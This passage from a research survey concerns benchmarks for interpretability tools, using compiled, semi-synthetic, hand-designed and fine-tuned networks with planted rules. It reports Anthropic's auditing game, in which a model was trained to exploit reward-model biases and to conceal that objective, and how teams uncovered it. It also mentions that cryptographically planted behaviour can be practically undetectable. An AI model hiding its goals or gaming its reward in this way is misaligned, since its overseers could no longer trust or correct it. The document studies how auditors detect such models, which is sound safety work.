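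Casper's method keeps the rule in whatever form training produces, including shortcuts and features spread over many neurons. It doesn't favour tools that rely on tidy weights. But his networks lack the other information that a large network stores, which might obscure the rule. The same is true of Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series of small networks trained on tasks such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence or finding the largest number in a list. These tasks have a short and obvious description, which makes an answer easier to recognise than in Casper's challenge, though the network may still have learned an unfamiliar procedure.

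### Programs compiled into weights

Organisers who want to know the mechanism in advance can compile a network instead of training one. Tracr, a compiler for transformers, takes a short program in the RASP language and calculates weights that carry it out. One of its standard programs computes what fraction of the symbols so far are a particular letter. Each step of the program is carried out by a known component, so organisers can mark an analyst's account of the mechanism component by component.

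A network compiled with Tracr looks very little like a trained one. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of the network's weights and activations are exactly zero, its features are not in superposition, and the program uses only a small part of the available activations. Tracr's developers tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions, but components that were entirely zero stayed that way.

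These properties make some analysis much easier. An analyst can ignore any component of a compiled network that is entirely zero, but has to decide which of many small effects matter in a trained one. A tool that removes apparently useless parts will therefore look better on compiled networks than it should. A sparse autoencoder is mainly meant to undo superposition, which compiled networks lack, so testing it on them shows little about how well it does this. Gupta and colleagues worry particularly about using compiled networks to develop tools, since developers may adjust a tool to regularities that trained networks lack.

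Compiled networks are still useful for finding bugs in interpretability methods. If a method cannot identify a two-step program when most of the weights are zero, its developers should find out why before applying it to anything larger.

### Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

Gupta and colleagues tried to combine a known mechanism with more natural weights. They started with circuits (the sets of components and connections that carry out a function) from compiled programs, and trained new transformers to use those circuits. The collection, InterpBench, has 86 networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs.

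Their method extends interchange intervention training, which uses the kind of swap described above. The trainers assign each step of the program to a component of the new network, such as an attention head. During training, they run the program on one input but replace one step's result with the result that step gives on another input. They make the corresponding swap in the network and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's. With enough of these swaps, each component learns to carry the result of its assigned step.

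The original method never tests the components outside the circuit, so a network can pass even if those components affect its output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes 3x + 2. Suppose the component assigned to the program computes 3x + 2, two components outside the circuit compute x and −x, and the network outputs the sum of all three. The last two cancel, so the network is always right and passes every swap on the assigned component. But if x is 1 and we replace the second component's value with its value from an input of 4, the output changes from 5 to 8.

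Strict interchange intervention training adds a penalty to close this loophole:

Σ Loss(y_b, output on input b with component V taken from input s)

Here y_b is the correct answer for b, V is a component outside the circuit, and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. Swapping V must leave the answer unchanged, so the penalty discourages cancelling units, which a red team might add to slow analysts down. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until each one passed every swap in the validation data, both inside and outside the circuit.

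This is strong evidence that the intended components compute the output, but the penalty covers only inputs from the task, and components outside the circuit can still contribute a constant. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the circuit did affect the output. They note that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but also that many researchers consider this test unreliable.

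They also checked whether the networks were realistic. For one task, the weights in one layer were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network and very differently from Tracr's. For 11 tasks, they ran ACDC, a method that finds circuits by intervening on connections, and removed the connections outside the circuits it found. The new networks' remaining accuracy followed the pattern of ordinary networks more closely than the compiled networks' did.

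Both checks compare against a small network trained on the same toy task. An ordinary network might have similar weights and still use a different algorithm. The training also puts each step of the program into one component, while ordinary networks may spread a step over several heads or layers. Each network performs a single task, so it has too few features to show superposition, which is why Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders.

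On these networks, ACDC scored significantly higher than subnetwork probing, which learns a set of on/off switches for the components. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison on fewer tasks, some of them compiled, had found the two about equal. But Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained until every swap succeeded. Unlike ACDC, subnetwork probing and ordinary edge attribution patching rely on gradients, so part of ACDC's lead may come from the way the circuits were imposed rather than from any general advantage.

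Gupta and colleagues suggest that a method that fails on InterpBench will also fail on the most advanced language models. The small gradients are a reason to doubt this, since ordinary networks may not have them.

### Whether methods rank alike on both kinds of network

*MIB* allows a direct but limited comparison because it tests circuit-finding methods on both a semi-synthetic network, trained in the style of InterpBench, and several ordinary language models. The comparison below uses the same task for each network. Given a sentence such as "Ana and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", the network should continue with "Ana".

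In the semi-synthetic network the true circuit is known, so the score is the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing should give about 0.5. In ordinary models the true circuit is unknown. The developers instead keep only the connections that a method ranks highest and see how much of the model's behaviour remains. Let m(N) be how strongly the full model prefers the right name to the wrong one, m(C_k) the same preference when only a fraction k of the connections remain, and m(∅) the preference when none do. Then

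f(k) = (m(C_k) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

is 1 when the reduced model behaves like the full one. The score is the average gap between f(k) and 1 over all sizes of circuit:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

A CMD of 0 is perfect.

Most of the methods estimate how much changing the signal on a connection would change the output. Exact edge patching measures this one connection at a time, while edge attribution approximates it with gradients. The variants differ in what replaces the original signal. Integrated gradients improve the approximation by taking several steps, starting from either the inputs or the activations. Node attribution scores whole components instead of connections. Learned masking trains a switch for each connection, and information flow routes search for components with similar signals.

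| Method | Semi-synthetic (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution, values from a contrasting input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Edge attribution, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution, optimised values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
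| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Node attribution, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact edge patching has the best score on GPT-2 but does worse than random circuits on the semi-synthetic network, so a method can succeed on an ordinary network even if it fails on a small artificial one. The method also did poorly on Qwen-2.5, so artificial storage cannot fully explain the failure. The developers suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

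A rank correlation summarises the rest of the table. It is 1 if two columns put the methods in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Without random circuits and exact edge patching, the correlation between the two ordinary models is about 0.89, and the semi-synthetic network's correlation is about 0.35 with GPT-2 and 0.58 with Qwen-2.5. With exact edge patching included, the correlation between the ordinary models is 0.47, and the semi-synthetic network's is about 0 with GPT-2 and 0.65 with Qwen-2.5.

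We would expect this if semi-synthetic networks changed the ranking of the methods, but the data are inconclusive. There is only one semi-synthetic network, and it has a different score from the others. Random circuits scored 0.44 on it instead of the expected 0.5 or so, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise. Some broad differences carry over. Node attribution ranks near the bottom everywhere, and integrated gradients on activations rank at or near the top. The finer ordering is less dependable. For example, using average values ranks second on the semi-synthetic network but seventh of ten on GPT-2.

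A fairer comparison would be relatively easy to make. CMD does not require a known circuit, so organisers could calculate it for semi-synthetic networks too. They could also train several ordinary networks of the same size on the same task, which would separate the effect of the imposed circuit from the effects of size and general knowledge.

### Networks designed by hand as puzzles

In the most artificial networks, a person designs the whole computation. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes such a network, which the trading firm published as a puzzle with all its weights. The network outputs 0 for nearly every text it is given. Solvers had to work out what it was doing and eventually find a text that produced a different output.

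One solver, a university student named Alex, saw immediately that nobody had trained the network, because all its weights were whole numbers. The last two layers were fairly easy to read. They compare 16 computed numbers with 16 stored ones. Let r(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a computed number v and a stored number x, the layers calculate

r(v − x − 1) − 2r(v − x) + r(v − x + 1)

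This is 1 if v equals x and 0 for any other whole number. The final unit adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it gives a positive output only if every number matches.

The thousands of earlier layers were much harder. Alex looked for recognisable parts by eye but found none. He then treated the network as a system of equations and simplified it from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but his solver never finished. Another kind of solver got stuck at 20,000 variables. He finally made progress by thinking about the person who had made the puzzle. It had to be solvable and interesting, and brute force had failed, so perhaps it contained a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function. Alex compared the network's internal values with several common hash functions, and MD5 matched.

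MD5 turns a text into a 128-bit hash. The network computes the hash of its input and compares it with a stored value. A random input would match with a probability of about 1 in 2¹²⁸, so guessing at random was impractical. But hints in the puzzle suggested that the text was two English words. Alex's list of 10,000 common words didn't contain the answer, but a longer list did.

Very little of this resembles work on a trained network. Jane Street designed the network so that solvers could not use gradients to work backwards from the output, and a sparse autoencoder would have no learned features to find. But the exact whole-number weights allowed Alex to merge nodes without changing the result, which is rarely possible with trained weights. He also recognised the answer because MD5 was on a list of known functions. Researchers have no such list for what a network may have discovered about cells,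 and no designer has made sure that they can work it out.

A red team could make the storage even harder to analyse by optimising it against a tool it expects the analysts to use. At the extreme, cryptographic constructions can make some planted behaviour practically impossible to detect. Analysts would learn even less about ordinary networks from failing on such a network than from failing on Jane Street's puzzle.

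A network with hand-written weights can also differ from the rule its designers intended. Alex noticed that the network produced the wrong MD5 value for texts longer than 32 characters. He spent two days tracing the fault to the first seven layers, where the network stored the text's length incorrectly, and tried to use it to reverse the hash. When he wrote to Jane Street, he learned that the bug was unintentional.

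## Planting a rule by training, and the traces this leaves

A large language model has billions of weights, so red teams rarely write a rule into one by hand. They usually train the model further on material that conveys the rule. Training determines how the model stores the rule, which could make the concealment realistic. But the material is often all about one subject, and this can leave a trace in the model's activations that reveals the subject. Analysts may then score well without working out the rule.

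### Documents, demonstrations and preferences

To plant the approval rule from the first section by synthetic document fine-tuning, the red team asks another language model to write thousands of texts that treat the rule as a fact about the world. One might be a company memo containing a complaint that the system turns down anything with a risk score of 70 or more. The planted model then trains on these texts by predicting each next word, as in its original training. Afterwards it can probably state the rule but may not follow it.

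A model can learn a rule through supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, each of which pairs a request with the correct decision under that rule. When the demonstrations are conversations that display the rule, this is called transcript distillation.

Another method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Wang and colleagues used to replant some of Pando's rules. For each preference pair (a better and a worse response to the same request), it adjusts the weights to lower

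−log σ(β [log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − log(p(l) / p₀(l))])

Here p(w) and p(l) are the probabilities that the model gives to the better and the worse response, p₀ is the corresponding probability before this training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Features the two responses share, such as a polite tone, largely cancel out.

Reinforcement learning needs no prepared responses. The model writes its own, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

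### A model with a hidden objective

The game that Anthropic reported used all of these methods except preference pairs, on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The planted rule was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. Developers use reward models, which are trained to imitate human ratings, to score responses during reinforcement learning. Because a reward model is imperfect, it may give high scores to responses that people don't want. The red team made up 52 such biases. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in them, and to responses that give a country's population whenever they mention the country.

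The red team began with the documents. It wrote a description of a fictional Oxford study that had discovered the biases and gave it to another model, which listed suitable types of document for each bias, generated ideas for each type, and then wrote the documents. After training on 522,670 of them, the planted model assigned an average probability of 90% to the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about the fictional research, up from 42%.

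The red team produced demonstrations by telling the model to maximise its reward-model score and to plan each response in a private section first. They then deleted the instruction and the plan, which left ordinary questions with oddly biased answers. The model trained on about 74,000 of these examples.

The last stage was a short run of reinforcement learning. A program rewarded each response for the biases it exploited and penalised it heavily for mentioning them, so this stage also taught the model to conceal its objective.

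The demonstrations and rewards targeted only 47 of the biases. The model had read about the other five in the documents, but the red team removed any demonstration in which they could have applied. The table shows the percentage of opportunities in which the model exploited a bias.

| Stage of training | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 23 | 17 |
| After the documents | 21 | 20 |
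| After the demonstrations | 33 | 34 |
| After reinforcement learning | 37 | 45 |

The rates before planting are above zero because ordinary models sometimes put chocolate in recipes too. The documents alone hardly changed the model's behaviour. After the later stages, the rate for the held-out biases rose from about 20% to 45%, which should not have happened if those stages had only taught the model 47 separate habits. A model that skipped the documents but went through the other stages reached only 20%. The planted model was therefore applying what it had read about reward models to cases where nobody had shown it what to do.

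A few demonstrations of held-out biases had slipped past the filter, so the researchers trained another version without any demonstrations. The held-out biases still became more common. But the reinforcement learning did not exclude held-out biases, so a response that earned its reward through a trained bias could also have contained a held-out one. The model trained without the documents also learned the trained biases relatively poorly, so it is a less clean comparison.

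In another test, the researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which described a new bias, such as a preference for blocks of code. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer contained a needless block of code. Over the later stages of training, the model became more likely to adopt a preference attributed to reward models than one attributed to another group, such as mathematicians. The model that had never read the documents showed a weaker form of this effect, and the researchers do not know why.

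Together, the tests let the red team record a general rule in its answer key instead of a list of habits. They also suggest that the rule was hard to see in the model's behaviour. On average, a trained bias appeared in 37% of the responses where it could have, up from 23% before planting, and an analyst would struggle to notice that increase in a handful of responses.

### The blind game

Four teams who knew nothing about the rule then had about a day to investigate the model for anything concerning. After that, the red team would point out the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and give the teams up to two more days to explain it. This habit was one of the held-out biases. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to what the model had learned about reward models and list more than 90% of the biases.

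Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The samples included a large collection of ordinary text in which the red team had hidden the synthetic documents, at a rate of one in 10,000. The fourth team, researchers from outside the company, could only send prompts to the model.

| Team | Access | Hours worked (total researcher-hours) | What led to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
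| 1 | Weights and data | 1.5 (1.5) | A sparse autoencoder feature |
| 2 | Weights and data | 11 (31) | Autoencoder features and prefilled responses |
| 3 | Weights and data, no autoencoders | 6 (10) | Prefilled responses and keyword search |
| 4 | Prompts only | Over 14 (over 70) | Did not find it |

The times for the successful teams measure how long they took to discover the documents. After that, they could list the biases by searching the data or asking the model.

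A single researcher found Team 1's solution. He gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." He then looked through the autoencoder features active on that sentence and found one about reward-model biases. Among the texts that activated this feature most, he saw the synthetic documents.

Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its strange habits. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film. Through a related feature, the team found demonstrations from which the red team had forgotten to delete the private planning sections. The team then used prefilling, in which it wrote the start of such a section and let the model continue. This revealed more habits. When the team put the habits into one prompt, the eighth most active feature was about reward-model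 biases.

Team 3 also used prefilling, starting the model's response with a supposedly private plan that broke off after "I should remember not to mention". It sampled hundreds of continuations, and some mentioned reward models or an Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for in the data. Just before trying them, the team searched for Carlos Mendoza, a fictional name from one of the model's responses. It found a synthetic document about a different Carlos Mendoza, because the model that wrote the documents used the name often.

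Team 3 had the weights but only ever prompted the model, so its main advantage over Team 4 was the training data, though the teams also had different members. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the biases. In principle it could have found them all, because the model would describe the Oxford study and list all 52 biases when asked about it directly, but nobody on the team knew about the study.

There is only weak evidence that the autoencoder explains Team 1's speed. The researcher originally belonged to a larger team, which the organisers split after he found the answer quickly, so his time is the fastest of several people's. A colleague who tried an early version of the task with the same access found nothing in nine hours.

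Anthropic also tested a much simpler method that does not use the planted model. A small language model ranked the texts in the data by how similar their meaning was to Team 1's sentence, and a synthetic document came 20th. The autoencoder may therefore have succeeded, as this search did, because the sentence and the synthetic documents were both about the behaviour of AI systems.

When the researchers started from an example of the behaviour, such as a conversation in which the model put chocolate in a recipe, the autoencoder still led to features about reward-model biases. The search usually failed because the conversation had nothing to do with AI on the surface. This suggests the autoencoder can reveal something about the model that is not obvious from the text. But the researchers tried these examples after the game, when they already knew the answer, and they say more blind tests are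 needed.

The red team's method made the documents easier to find. They shared a recognisable style and appeared next to each other in the data, so finding one meant finding several. A more basic problem is that they stated the rule in plain words. A scientist studying a network trained on cell images also has the training data, but no image comes with a text explaining what the network will learn from it.

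### An open replication

The original model was not public, which limited what other researchers could try on it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, and released the trained model and its training data. They used the original documents but replaced the demonstrations and reinforcement learning with preference pairs. For each prompt, they sampled six responses, counted the biases each exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest. They then used more preference pairs to train the model to resist questioning.

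DPO made both the trained and the held-out biases more common. When Sheshadri and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses, the trained biases became more common, but the held-out ones became rarer than they had been after training on the documents.

They suggest that their filter was responsible. Suppose it fails to remove a poem that doesn't end with a verse about itself. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to leave out the verse. In a preference pair, both poems probably lack the verse, so its absence doesn't favor either one, and the model still learns that responses with more biases are better. But supervised fine-tuning had raised the held-out biases in the original model, so its effect seems to depend on the details of the data or the model.

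The replication was less convincing on new biases from news articles. The gap by which the model favoured reward models over other groups grew only slightly in the Llama model, compared with 11 percentage points in the original. The two models exploit many of the same biases, but the general rule may be weaker in the Llama model.

Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for traces of the rule with an autoencoder that someone else had trained on the original Llama, so it had never processed the synthetic documents. One of the 20 most active features responded when the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or adding a needless decimal place. The feature also responded to the synthetic documents. But in the original Llama it was mainly active on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an analyst seeing it might not have thought of reward models. Nobody tested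 this by running a blind game on the model.

### Reading the topic from activation differences

The successful teams in the blind game all got their answer from the training data. For many models with planted rules, analysts may not need that data, because they can read the rule's topic from the model itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* by model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after the training that planted the rule.

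Their method runs both versions of the model on 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the rule. It records the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens and calculates the average difference:

δⱼ = average over texts of (h_planted,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

where h is the list of activations at token j. Effects that depend on the individual text tend to average out, which leaves the shift that planting added to every text.

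An analyst can turn this difference into words with the logit lens or a similar technique called Patchscope. In Patchscope, the analyst gives the model a prompt that repeats a few arbitrary words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends in a placeholder. The analyst then replaces the activations at the placeholder with the difference, scaled to a suitable size, and sees which words the model predicts next. For a model trained on documents with false advice about baking cakes, the top prediction was "Culinary".

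The analyst can also steer the model by adding a scaled copy of the difference at every token while the model answers an unrelated prompt. When the researchers steered the cake model this way and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cake-baking method.

The method also worked on a model trained only on number sequences that earlier researchers had designed to give it a preference for cats. The difference decoded to words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", none of which appeared in the training data. The trace can therefore reflect what a model has learned as well as the words in its training data.

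Minder and colleagues tested 33 planted models, based on seven ordinary models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (weights). Twenty had learned false facts from documents, and six had learned to give harmful advice on subjects such as medicine or investing. Another six played a guessing game in which they had to keep a word secret, and the last was the model with a preference for cats.

An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to say what each model had learned. It received the decoded words and examples of steered text, and in some runs it could also send a few prompts to both the planted and the original model. Other agents got no activation readings and relied on the models' responses. A separate language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For a planted fact, identifying the broad topic earned a 2, and higher grades required details, such as a recommended oven temperature of 450 degrees.

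| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| With activation readings, no queries | 82% | 24% |
| With activation readings, 5 queries | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box, 50 queries | 39% | 1% |

The readings greatly helped even an agent that could not question the model. But the agent with readings and five queries scored 4 or 5 on only 30% of the models, so it often found the topic without many of the details. The benefit of the readings also varied with what the red team had planted. Black-box agents did very well on the guessing game because those models' replies made it explicit that they were playing it.

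Organisers might try to prevent this by withholding the version of the model from just before the planting. Minder and colleagues tested something close to this on ten of the models with false facts, by comparing them with an earlier version from before chat training. The difference then included the effects of chat training as well as the planted fact, but the agents' grades did not change significantly. Withholding the immediate predecessor therefore offers little protection if an earlier version is public.

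Planted models also may not all have a trace like this. The documents in the blind game described many different habits, but all of them concerned reward models, so one might expect a strong trace in that model too. Anthropic briefly tried another form of model diffing, based on autoencoders, on its model and found it ineffective, but did not investigate it enough to be confident.

### Why the trace appears

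Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting, in which the model adapts to peculiarities of its training data at the expense of other text. Every document in the cake collection is about cakes, so a model trained only on that collection can improve its predictions by assuming from the first word that the text will be about cakes. The training data includes no other text on which this assumption would make its predictions worse.

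A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. A language model's loss on a word is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that word. Suppose "cake" makes up 1 in 50 words in the documents but 1 in 10,000 in ordinary text, and the model raises its probability for "cake" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50 everywhere. Its loss falls by log 200 ≈ 5.3 whenever "cake" appears and rises by about 0.02 on every other word, because slightly less probability is left for those words. On average, the loss falls by about 0.09 per word on the documents and rises by about 0.02 per word on ordinary text.

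If the trace works like this, removing it should make the model worse on the documents and better on ordinary text. To test this, the researchers ran the planted and original models side by side and replaced the planted model's activations with

h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_planted

where P keeps only the part of the activations that lies along the difference δ, and I − P keeps everything else. In a model with only two activations, suppose that δ points along the first. If the planted model's activations are (5, 3) and the original's are (1, 2), the new ones are (1, 3).

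The researchers did this for three planted facts in each of three small models. On the documents, the loss rose clearly in all three models, so the trace had been helping the models predict them. On ordinary text, the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models, as the overfitting account predicts. For the Gemma model, the loss rose slightly, but by about as much as when the researchers replaced the activations along unrelated directions. They think planting the facts had changed this model so much that inserting any of the original activations disrupted it. The overfitting account therefore has good support in two models and partial support in the third.

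### Broader training and mixed data

If a shared topic causes the trace, more varied training should leave a weaker one. Minder and colleagues found little or no detectable trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. Models adapted to a particular field, using images as well as text, had weaker but partly readable traces. A trace as strong as those in the planted models therefore seems to indicate narrow fine-tuning rather than fine-tuning in general.

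The researchers also tried to weaken the trace by mixing unrelated web text into the training data. They kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 web texts. Adding even 4,000 made the topic considerably harder to read. With 40,000, the agents' average grade never exceeded 2, and with 80,000, steering no longer brought the models' responses much closer to the documents.

In some cases, mixing also weakened the planted fact. The researchers measured how well the models had learned the fact by asking them to choose between the true and false versions, answer open questions about the subject, and judge which of two accounts was more plausible. In the smallest Llama model, mixing in only 4,000 web texts removed the trace but also noticeably weakened the fact. The loss was smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. Training on fewer documents had a similar drawback.

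When mixing unrelated data into the training set lowers the analysts' scores, the rule may be stored less conspicuously, or the model may have learned it more weakly. Organisers can distinguish the two by measuring the expression rate, which is how often the model follows the rule on inputs that should trigger it. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the rule, though later work found that mixing does not reliably help.

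### Detecting the training or recovering the rule

An analyst who reports that a model has learned unusual things about baking has detected narrow training. This may be an achievement in a safety audit, where the auditors do not know which subject to worry about. It also helps the analyst look for the rule, by asking the model about ovens and butter. But if the organisers give substantial credit for identifying the topic, a high score may mostly measure how well a tool detects narrow training.

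For the approval model, the decoded words might include "risk" and "approve". They would be much less likely to reveal that the cut-off is 70, or that a low risk score is not enough when logging is off. Two models with cut-offs of 60 and 70 might leave almost the same trace. An analyst who could tell them apart would have learned something about the rule itself.

A scientist also knows the topic already, and doesn't need a tool to discover that a network trained on cell images has learned about cells. If the network was trained only on those images from the start, there is no earlier version with any knowledge to compare it with, so the most successful tool on the 33 planted models would have nothing to subtract. Organisers who want a score to be informative about such a network could tell the analysts the topic at the beginning and give credit only for the details.

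## How the planting recipe changes scores when behaviour is matched

A red team can plant the same rule with documents, demonstrations or preference pairs, and can mix unrelated data into any of them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the resulting models are interchangeable tests of analysts' tools when they behave alike. They planted each of three rules with seven recipes, adjusted the training until the models followed their rule about equally often, and measured how well several interpretability tools revealed it. The results differed greatly between recipes, and a recipe that hid one rule well could leave another easy to find.

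AuditBench, a public collection of planted models, had already been used to compare documents with demonstrations, but its developers did not equalise how strongly the models expressed their rules. The first version of Szablewski and colleagues' study covered 54 models. The revised version covers 61, plus 96 that learned a rule by imitating another planted model.

### Three rules and seven recipes

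Each rule has a trigger and a reaction. When someone asks about baking a cake, the cake model gives advice based on eight false facts, such as an oven temperature of 450°F instead of 350°F. The food model favours Italian dishes when the choice of food is open. The military model brings up submarines whenever the subject is military.

Most of the models are versions of OLMo 2, a language model with about a billion weights. Its developers published all of its training data, so others can repeat a training stage with changes. The last stage the researchers needed was DPO on 378,301 preference pairs, which cover the range of subjects people ask a chat model about.

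For the integrated recipe, Szablewski and colleagues started from the version of OLMo before this stage, mixed the rule's data into the ordinary pairs, and reran the whole stage. The rule's data made up less than 2.5% of the total. For the food rule, they took pairs with prompts about food and had another language model rewrite the better response to recommend something Italian. For the military rule, they took suitable pairs from a different data set, rewrote the better response to mention submarines, and used the unedited version as the worse one. The cake pairs were entirely new, and the two responses in each differed only in one false fact.

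The integrated recipe is meant to approximate the original data as it would have looked had it happened to teach the rule. The model learns the rule alongside everything else in that stage, with no later stage devoted to it.

The other six recipes are post-hoc, meaning they start from the finished OLMo. Two use preference pairs, two use demonstrations (transcript distillation) and two use synthetic documents. For each type of data, one recipe uses only the rule's data and the other adds an equal amount of unrelated data.

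The researchers also planted the rules in Gemma 3, another model with about a billion weights. They didn't have Gemma's original preference data, so they ran OLMo's preference stage on the finished Gemma model and planted the integrated rule during that stage. The Gemma version of the integrated recipe is therefore a looser approximation to ordinary training.

### Matching the expression rate

A model that recommends Italian food in half of its answers is probably easier to analyse than one that does so in a tenth of them. To remove this difference, Szablewski and colleagues measured each model's expression rate on 435 prompts that should trigger its rule. The model answered each prompt once, and a language model judged whether the answer contained the reaction. The researchers then changed the learning rate and the amount of training until the expression rates of the six post-hoc models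 were close to that of the integrated one. The table gives the expression rates for the OLMo models, in per cent.

| Recipe | Cake | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 3.2 | 3.0 | 20.7 |
| Integrated preference pairs | 30.6 | 11.5 | 80.5 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 29.7 | 12.9 | 77.5 |
| Preference pairs, unmixed | 28.5 | 14.5 | 74.9 |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 29.0 | 9.2 | 76.6 |
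| Demonstrations, unmixed | 30.6 | 11.3 | 75.2 |
| Documents, mixed | 24.4 | 14.0 | excluded |
| Documents, unmixed | 23.4 | 11.5 | excluded |

To reach these rates, the unmixed food model needed only 224 documents, while the integrated one trained on all 378,301 preference pairs at a tenth of the learning rate.

Two further checks tested whether the models revealed their rules in ordinary use. On 1,000 ordinary prompts outside the trigger's subject, none of the trained models in the main comparison showed the reaction more than 1% of the time. The researchers also gave a language model samples of the models' ordinary answers, without telling it the rules, and asked it to guess what was unusual. It usually failed, but it did fairly well on the two OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left those two out.

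### What the tools recovered

The main tests use model diffing, in which each tool analyses the difference between the planted model's activations and those of the same model before the preference stage. All seven recipes therefore have the same reference point, and every difference reflects both ordinary preference training and the rule.

For the activation oracle, Szablewski and colleagues recorded these differences on 20 prompts unrelated to the rule. The oracle described what the differences contained, and a language model that wasn't given the rule read 250 of these descriptions at a time and guessed which behaviour training had introduced. Judges marked its guesses correct 41.1% of the time on average over the trained models, and 10.8% on average for models with the integrated recipe.

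For steering, another language model compared steered and unsteered answers to unrelated prompts, such as a request for a bedtime story, and guessed the rule. A grader scored the guess from 1 to 5. For both the oracle and steering, the integrated model had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score in every family of models with the same rule.

This is the most consistent pattern in the study, and it suggests that a rule learned alongside everything else is harder to read than the same rule learned in a separate stage. Szablewski and colleagues changed only the preference stage, so they didn't measure how much harder a rule would be to read if the model learned it even earlier. They expect that planting a rule earlier would make it progressively harder to detect.

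The logit lens gives the clearest view of how the other recipes compare. A judge who knew the rule picked out the related words among the 100 that the lens made most probable at each position in a text, and the researchers computed

score = average over positions j of Σ pⱼ(w)

where the sum runs over the related words w, and pⱼ(w) is the probability of w at position j. A score of 20% means that words related to the rule received a fifth of the probability on average. The table shows the highest score among the three layers tested, in per cent.

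| Recipe | Cake | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference pairs | 0.20 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 0.03 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| Preference pairs, unmixed | 0.07 | 0.88 | 20.8 |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 0.01 | 0.10 | 16.2 |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 0.04 | 0.09 | 68.7 |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1 | 0.12 | excluded |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4 | 0.04 | excluded |

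Testing only one rule would have misled organisers about which recipe hides rules best, because the ranking changes with the rule. With the submarine rule, demonstrations leave the clearest trace and the integrated recipe the faintest. With the food rule, demonstrations leave almost no trace, and the integrated model has the highest score of all. With the cake rule, only the documents leave much that the logit lens can read.

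Some of these scores are too small to interpret. The judges sometimes find related words by chance. To estimate how often, Szablewski and colleagues had the judge for each rule score models with a different rule. Many of the logit lens scores are no higher than this noise floor. Even the integrated food model's 2.4% is doubtful, because it comes from the middle layer, where, according to the paper, almost no reading exceeds the floor. The differences between the submarine models are much larger and harder to dismiss as noise.

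Sparse autoencoders did worst. The researchers had suitable ones only for Gemma, and tested them on 12 models by measuring what share of the features strengthened by planting had labels related to the rule. On ordinary prompts, only one model exceeded the noise floor, at 6.2% against 5.7%. On prompts about military subjects, all five submarine models exceeded the floor, but an analyst has to know the subject already to choose such prompts. The revised paper moved these results to an appendix. They come from one autoencoder at one layer of small models, so they are weak evidence about autoencoders in general.

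### The source of the data

The recipes differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference matters. A smaller experiment by Szablewski and colleagues isolates one of them. They planted the submarine rule again, using preference pairs and demonstrations that a language model had written from scratch instead of adapting existing ones. The training methods were the same, and the expression rates were roughly the same. The rule was harder to recover from the new models with every tool, though by widely varying margins, and the ranking of the training methods also changed. The researchers have not identified which features of the data caused these changes.

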